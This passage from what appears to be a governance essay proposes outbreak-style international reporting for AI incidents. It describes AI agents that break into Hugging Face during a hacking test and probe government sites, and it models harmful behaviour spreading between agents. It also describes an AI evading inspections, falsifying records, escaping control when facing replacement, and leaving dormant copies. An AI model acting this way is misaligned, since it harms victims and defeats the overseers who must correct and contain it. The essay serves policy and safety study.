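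No AI instrument yet sets the same minimum capacities for every state, as Annex 1 does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a starting point with six criteria for rating national reporting systems. These include whether a country has an official reporting channel, whether its rules cover near misses, and whether it has published records of specific incidents since 2024. The records criterion is the most valuable because a government cannot meet it just by passing a law. The criteria do not cover whether officials could contain an incident. For that, Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams drawn from national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

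### Hugging Face and the government websites

An IHR-style test for AI could keep the four questions of Annex 2 and the rule that two "yes" answers require notification. Only the last question would need rewording, to ask about restrictions on a service or company instead of travel or trade.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would easily qualify for reporting. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. The impact was serious because developers in many countries rely on the platform. The event was unusual because about 700 AI agents took part, according to the evaluator METR. International spread was also a risk because nothing would have confined such agents to American targets.

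Suppose companies had 24 hours to report an event to their government, which then had the IHR's 48 hours to assess it and 24 to notify other states. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so its report to the US contact point would have been due by 17 July and the US notification by 20 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due by 21 July and a US notification based on it by 24 July. Hugging Face's report would therefore have reached other countries four days earlier, but only if the rules did not first require proof that AI was the cause. If the attack had affected systems in France, where Hugging Face has many staff, France would have had to notify other states too.

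The existing laws fit the case badly. Nobody died or was injured, so California's reporting duty would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. If the EU code covered models under test, its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 25 July, counting from OpenAI's discovery. Ortega's proposal might not have covered the incident, because it applies only to systems that a company has released to the public.

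OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, as AP reported in September. The test is less certain here because, although the behaviour was unusual, probing a website without getting in may do no damage. If an agent had read patient records at an agency such as Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, the impact would have been serious and the US government would have had to notify. Without a break-in, the duty to notify depends on whether the agents could have found the same weakness in other countries' systems.

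In either case, OpenAI should have told the US contact point within 24 hours of discovering the activity, and the contact point should have warned the agency concerned. AP's report shows when the public learned of the probing, but not when the agency did. The American government would also have been the victim, the regulator and the reporting state, and it might well have hesitated to tell foreign governments about weaknesses in its websites. Furthermore, a deadline that runs from discovery never starts if an AI agent hides what it has done.

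### What a developer loses by reporting

A developer that discloses an incident may lose customers and face lawsuits, and regulators may delay its next model, giving competitors time to catch up. As in the earlier model of government reporting, disclosure pays only if the chance of exposure is high enough. Suppose a company expects disclosure to cost it $100 million and bring no help. If it conceals the incident and is caught, it loses the same $100 million plus a civil penalty, which in California is at most $1 million per violation. With one such penalty, reporting would pay only if the chance of exposure exceeded 99%. If a discovered cover-up cost the company another $100 million in lost trust, that threshold would fall to about 50%. Outside reports and protection for employees would therefore probably encourage disclosure more than the present fines do.

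Another way to encourage reporting is to reduce the risk to those who report. The EU code offers mild protection by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that India's guidelines go further and propose a national incident database to which companies could report without fear of penalty. Aviation provides the best argument for such protection. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and regulators learn about errors they would otherwise have missed.

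But a pilot who makes a mistake usually risks his own life, whereas an AI company can profit from taking risks with other people's. If reporting an incident gave a company immunity, careless developers could disclose every incident and leave the victims to pay. Immunity would also remove one of the few financial reasons to prevent incidents, particularly where safety rules are weak.

It makes more sense to give legal protection to the report than to the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to accept the report as evidence but let victims prove the same facts from computer logs and witnesses. Near misses could get full protection, since they leave no victims to compensate and are the easiest incidents for companies to conceal. Companies would still have an incentive to stay silent, because they would worry that lawyers could use a report to work out where to look for evidence. Keeping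 reports confidential would help, but it would also reduce public scrutiny somewhat.

### Are existing bodies or national rules enough?

Existing treaties cover some of the worst outcomes. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the resulting outbreak would fall under the IHR like any other. If an AI system caused a reactor accident with effects abroad, the 1986 convention on early notification would require a warning. This is a good argument against a large new treaty that duplicates existing ones. But the IHR would apply only once there was a disease risk to report, and the nuclear convention only after an accident. Neither would require a warning about stolen model weights or an AI agent running outside anyone's control. A reporting system for AI could be limited to that earlier stage.

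AI has no technical body with WHO's standing, country offices and power to make binding rules, and this obstacle is harder to overcome. Chatham House regards the international network of AI safety institutes as the most promising home for crisis teams, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with leading developers, but China is not a member. Truby prefers the United Nations, which includes China but has less technical access. The United States is also unlikely to accept a strong central body soon. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

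A reporting system could start without a central body. Under the nuclear convention, a state can warn affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments could do the same for AI through national contact points, and the US–China channel would be one such link. But they would lose an independent office that can question a government that stays silent, which proved useful during SARS. Small countries would lose the most, because they have no bilateral channel and little influence over the states where the developers are.

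Some would regulate developers directly rather than work through states. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and one national agency with the powers Ortega proposes could inspect a model, find the cause of an incident and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. WHO has no comparable powers over governments. For incidents inside American companies, such an agency would probably be faster and more useful than any international system.

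Its authority would stop at the border, though. It could not compel a Chinese developer to report, and it would have little control over people running models whose weights anyone can download. It would also answer to one government, which might prefer to keep a domestic company's failure quiet. Direct regulation therefore corresponds to the part of the IHR that gets reports from clinics to the national government. A separate rule would still have to require governments to warn other countries.

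## Where the comparison between AI and an evolving pathogen fails

An outbreak-style system for AI makes most sense if dangerous behaviour spreads among AI agents roughly as a disease spreads among people. Researchers have recently expressed that idea mathematically and tested parts of it.

### Mutation, contagion and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain how hundreds of AI agents could join the attack on Hugging Face when a single agent rarely does such a thing. Its epidemic model, developed at the Chinese company Tencent, has three processes. In "accidental mutation", an AI agent on an ordinary task finds a forbidden shortcut by itself. In "contagion", another agent receives the plan to use that shortcut, perhaps in a message or a shared file, and acts on it. In "self-correction", an affected agent recognises the problem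 and stops. The AI model's weights stay the same throughout. The plan spreads as text in the agents' working context, so restarting an agent can clear it, but the agent can pick it up again later.

Even a rare mutation becomes likely given enough opportunities. Similarly, if an AI agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing a forbidden shortcut at each decision, the chance of at least one such choice in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. But this calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, and copies of one AI model may well fail together.

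Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on the reproduction number, which in the simplest case is

R0 = d × q

where d is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches and q is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. With d = 4 and q = 0.4, R0 is 1.6 and the outbreak can grow, although it may still fizzle out if the first few agents happen not to pass the behaviour on. If better training lowers q to 0.2, R0 is 0.8 and the chain dies out after affecting five agents on average, including the first.

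Operators can also lower d. An agent that reaches two others an hour and stays affected for two hours has a d of 4. If its operators isolate it after one hour, d falls to 2 and R0 is again 0.8. Health workers do the same when they isolate patients sooner. The best reason to borrow from public health is that early isolation works in both cases even if nobody knows how the outbreak began.

Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated work tasks, such as paying refunds and handling medical e-mail, to measure how readily AI models adopt bad behaviour. They gave each model a normal version of the task, a direct request to do something harmful, or an instruction to continue unfinished work in which another AI was about to do the same harmful thing. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action.

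| AI model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks after exposure to another model's unfinished work. An AI model that seldom starts harmful behavior may readily continue it. But each model tried each version of a task only once, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The unfinished work also came from a model with weakened safeguards, so it may not resemble what a normal agent would pass on.

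Wu and colleagues separately checked whether agents could reach each other. They examined 14 ways of running AI tests and found that one common type of setup let two supposedly separate test environments exchange data. They acknowledge that they never combined this work with the other half of the study. They did not observe unsafe behaviour starting by itself and spreading from agent to agent.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer, with an attack that spread among simulated personal assistants through files their users shared. In groups of 30, each assistant affected early passed the attack to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. That number fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out, which is also how many epidemics slow down. This is decent evidence for contagion, but the researchers planted the attack, so it doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

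### A population threshold

In an ordinary epidemic model, one case can start an outbreak. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes a situation in which a small group of agents would die out but a larger group of the same agents would grow.

They imagine agents that work together to gain computing resources and start more agents. In each round, the group succeeds with probability p. Success adds k new agents for every existing one, and a share m of the existing agents is lost whatever happens, for example because someone shuts them down. The group grows if p is greater than m/k. If the agents worked alone, p would not depend on how many there were. Agents that share discoveries succeed more often in larger groups, which Crawley and Tanaka write as

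p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where N is the size of the group, p₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size N₀, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to m/k gives the critical size:

N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − m/k)]^(1/β)

In one example, a developer tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. They need a 20% success rate to grow in number, so the group shrinks and the test looks reassuring. But if β, which measures how much collaboration helps, is 0.035, the same agents would grow in number once there were more than about 463 of them. If collaboration helped twice as much (β = 0.07), the threshold would be only about 86.

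Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend "population pacing", in which developers gradually enlarge groups of agents under controlled conditions and measure how the groups' abilities change. They point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. The figures in the example are invented, and nobody has shown that current systems are near such a threshold. The basic version also assumes that computing resources never run short and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth.

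If a group of AI agents would shrink by itself once reduced below some threshold, responders would not have to find every agent, an advantage they lack with viruses.

### Selection without foresight

A virus can evolve to evade a test without any plan to do so. If the test misses one variant, people who carry it stay out of quarantine and infect more others, so the variant becomes more common. AI behaviour can evolve in a similar way. For *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers had a language model rewrite prompts meant to spread a belief among AI agents, scored each version by how well it spread, and repeated the process over several generations. But they gave the model the goal and its scores, so it could predict which changes might help a prompt spread, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they help a virus spread.

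A more capable AI system might anticipate surveillance. It could behave well during inspections, falsify records, or break into the email of the people trying to stop it. Such behavior would make control much harder and would weaken the IHR's rules on sharing information. Unlike a virus, an AI system with access to one government's network could read the warnings that WHO sends to every state under Article 11, and might learn what all the other governments planned to do. Verification under Article 10 has a similar weakness, because a government could answer WHO honestly using data that the AI system had altered.

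Public health has some experience of intelligent opposition, since governments have hidden outbreaks and mobs have attacked clinics. WHO responded to concealment by using sources that the government did not control. The same principle applies to AI, and Wu and colleagues recommend keeping logs and the power to intervene out of the monitored agent's reach. Responders could also use phones and paper for the most sensitive decisions, though this would slow them somewhat.

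An AI system's foresight might even help people contain it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that good preparations could deter an AI system from trying to escape human control by making it less sure of success, whereas a virus can't be deterred. This benefit is rather speculative because it depends on how the AI system weighs risks. Gruetzemacher also suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may try to escape despite the risk.

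### A maker with logs and an off switch

Most pathogens arise naturally, so investigators have to reconstruct their history from patients and animals. An AI model is easier to control because its developer trained it, holds its weights, often has records of what it did, and can stop every copy on its own servers. Scientific proof of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak depended on tissue that two pathologists had hidden. An AI developer could often find equivalent evidence within days, if it kept its logs and chose to search them.

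The developer of an AI system may know more about an incident than anyone in the affected country. A rule modelled only on Article 6, which puts the duty to report on that country, could therefore miss the best-informed source. Basing the duty only on where the AI model came from, which is how the US Treasury secretary described the US–China channel, would leave out the victims. It would be better to have both duties and accept some duplicate reports.

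A developer cannot switch off stolen copies of its model or copies that others run from published weights. Records may also leave important questions unanswered. Wu and colleagues note that the public reports on OpenAI's agents describe a shared message board but do not establish how so many agents found it.

Some pathogens do have a keeper, the laboratory that stores them, which makes the comparison with AI stronger in those cases. But the IHR give outsiders no right to see a laboratory's records. AI rules that copied this arrangement would waste the main advantage of knowing who made the system. To use that advantage, the rules would need to require developers to preserve their logs after an incident and show them to an investigator.

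### Minutes instead of weeks

Suppose each affected AI agent affects 1.6 others, and each step takes five minutes. After 30 steps, or two and a half hours, more than a million agents would be newly affected at each step, if there were that many to reach. A disease with the same R0 but five days between one case and the next would take five months to get that far. The IHR allow countries a total of 72 hours to assess an event and notify it. That is quick enough for the disease, but a report on the AI agents would come far too late to affect the first wave.

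Real spread may be much slower, because it depends on the channel. In the *Share-Borne* simulations, the attack spread only when users exchanged files. The number of affected assistants rose fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps, without the explosive growth in the example above. This limit doesn't apply to agents that message each other directly.

People can also slow the process for reasons unrelated to the technology. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and 2025, using a public database built largely on press reports, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They propose sorting each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". Because statistical models could not do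 this reliably from incident counts, they would leave the decision to experts. This approach works well for harms that build up over months, such as deepfake fraud, but an expert panel would be no use in the first hour of a fast incident.

For those incidents, containment has to be automatic and come before any report. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit-breakers for AI. A false alarm that triggers one would interrupt a service people may need, whereas an unnecessary notification mostly takes up some of officials' time. Reporting within a day would still be worthwhile after an automatic stop, because other organisations may be running the same AI model and need to know what went wrong.

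### Identical copies

People differ in age, health and immunity, so many of those exposed to even a dangerous virus escape serious harm. Copies of one AI model share weaknesses, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others. Farmers face a similar problem when they plant a single variety of a crop.

Differences between AI models can slow an outbreak. *Contagion Networks* (2026) applies epidemic mathematics to preferences that spread among AI agents judging one another's work, and derives "diversity thresholds" for these cascades. As a rough illustration, suppose each affected agent reaches two others, and treat the harm rates that Wu and colleagues measured as q, although they warn that the rates are not estimates of q. R0 would be 1.9 (2 × 0.95) if every agent used the most susceptible of their four AI models, and 0.8 if every agent used the least susceptible. An even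 mixture of the two would give 1.35, so diversity would slow the outbreak without stopping it.

Identical copies of an AI system share the same flaws, which makes the first wave of harm worse, but recovery is quicker because the same fix works for every copy. A developer can update all the copies on its servers within hours, faster than any vaccination campaign could reach a population.

The IHR's decision instrument uses case numbers and travel history, which are less reliable guides to the danger from an AI system. A single failure on one computer may reveal a weakness in thousands of copies across dozens of countries, so the danger can be international before there is a second case. The best answer is already in the IHR, which require a state to report even one case of smallpox. Governments could treat a serious flaw in a widely used AI model the same way.

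The shared fix won't reach everything. People who have downloaded a model may keep using the old version. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept affecting new assistants for 41 time steps. The paper argues that clearing an assistant's memory would therefore not end an outbreak, because the assistant could read another affected file. Responders would have to track down both the files and the assistants, much as health workers have to close a contaminated well and treat the people who drank from it.

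### A case with several addresses

A patient is in one place at a time, but an AI incident can involve several countries at once. Suppose a Brazilian company rents servers in Ireland to run an American AI model, and the agent damages a bank in Japan. A rule like Article 6 would require the state where the event occurred to report it, but that could be Ireland, where the agent ran, or Japan, where the damage happened. It is also unclear which government an international body would consult before declaring an emergency under a rule like Article 12. Restrictions under a rule like Article 43 would do little, because if Japan blocked traffic from Ireland, the company could rent servers in Singapore the same afternoon.

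This is less of a problem for reporting than it seems. The hantavirus ship also had links to several states, and a report from any one of them was enough to alert WHO. An AI rule could require a report from every state that hosts the servers, the operator, the developer or a victim. Some governments might wait for others to report first, so each would need its own deadline. Firms that rent out servers also keep account and billing records, which could help officials find the other states concerned, as passenger lists did for the ship.

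Stopping the agent is harder, since every country that hosts a copy may need to act at about the same time. Gruetzemacher concedes that one state could not manage a widely distributed incident without other states' cooperation or a violation of their sovereignty, and that the proposed framework does not address this. The IHR offer little help, because WHO cannot even send a team into a country that refuses.

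### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Where control can still be regained, the response depends on the cause. Loss of control is accidental when no AI system is trying to escape. For example, many systems may interact too fast for people to follow, like trading programs in a market crash, or a society may come to depend on AI so heavily that it can't switch it off. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control.

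| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Can be contained within about one data centre | Automatic kill switches; sealed-off test environments; points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolating the system; using other AI against it |
| Requires limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks | Cutting network connections; denying the system computing power; an international response |
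| Requires an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Shutting down electricity and production |

Outbreak-style methods fit fast accidents well. If the harm comes from connections between systems, breaking enough of those connections ends it, just as an epidemic ends when each case keeps infecting fewer than one other person on average. Governments can openly share what they know and lift restrictions once the harm subsides. These methods fit slow accidents, in which people gradually become dependent on AI, much less well, because there may never be a distinct event to report.

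An adversary adapts to what responders do, so governments would have to limit who knew their plans, get senior political approval for each step, and keep every measure in place until they had verified that the danger was over. Such a response is closer to crisis defence than to public health, and Gruetzemacher takes the idea of graduated steps from nuclear strategy.

The difference is clearest when authorities must decide whether an incident is over. Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, a rule that works because the virus does not time its spread to avoid detection. A hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and restart when governments reconnected their networks, so 42 days without activity would be weak evidence that the incident had ended.

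Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and accepts that an accident among closely connected systems can look like an attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face show the difficulty on a smaller scale. They attacked the company deliberately but seem to have done so to succeed at a test. People regained control, so the break-in was not a loss of control under Gruetzemacher's narrow definition.

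Shutting down the power supply by mistake could harm billions of people. It therefore makes sense to begin with the same report and the same automatic stops for both kinds of incident, since operators can easily reverse these steps. Governments would move to the adversarial measures only if they had evidence that the system was working around the first ones. The drawback is that a capable adversary would gain some time, which it might use to copy itself.

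Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, make a similar distinction between misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and "pure malfunctions". They argue that malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment. They also distinguish true loss of control from "deviations", which cause some harm but fall short of a national emergency. Most reports to a monitoring system would probably concern deviations, and public health methods are adequate for those.

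### Would these rules excuse developers?

Words like "mutation" and "contagion" make an AI incident sound like bad luck. If incidents must be reported whatever their source, a developer that ignored obvious risks sends the same first report as one that took every reasonable precaution. Critics may fairly worry that companies would describe preventable failures as outbreaks.

The research on contagion gives critics some good evidence, because it shows how much the spread depends on design. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, one testing tool gave each test its own network, and an attempt to connect two of them directly failed. Another tool put its tests on a shared network, and data passed between them. A developer who chooses between these designs is partly choosing d. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an off-the-shelf filter caught every affected memory from its main attack, though it also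 flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The assistant software in the study did not use such a filter by default. Stix and colleagues advise giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, and people make that decision too.

A court can still examine an AI company's decisions even if incidents are reported regardless of their source. Separating reporting from liability works badly between governments, partly because of sovereign immunity. Private AI companies have no such immunity, so the separation should work better for AI than for outbreaks.

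Requiring AI developers to report and explain incidents would work only if the evidence survived. A first report could be due within hours and leave the cause open. A second, based on preserved logs, could be due some weeks later. A developer that knows it will have to explain the incident may hesitate to send the first report. But customers, server companies and victims often hold records of the same event, so silence is riskier for a company than for a government with a few sick people in a remote province.

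The harder case is an accident among AI agents from several companies that all took reasonable care. A court might find nobody at fault, even though the companies together created the danger and earned money from it. Liability without fault, as in the treaty on space objects, would protect the victims. Lawmakers would have to decide how to divide the compensation among the companies, and whether someone who publishes an AI model for free should pay a share.
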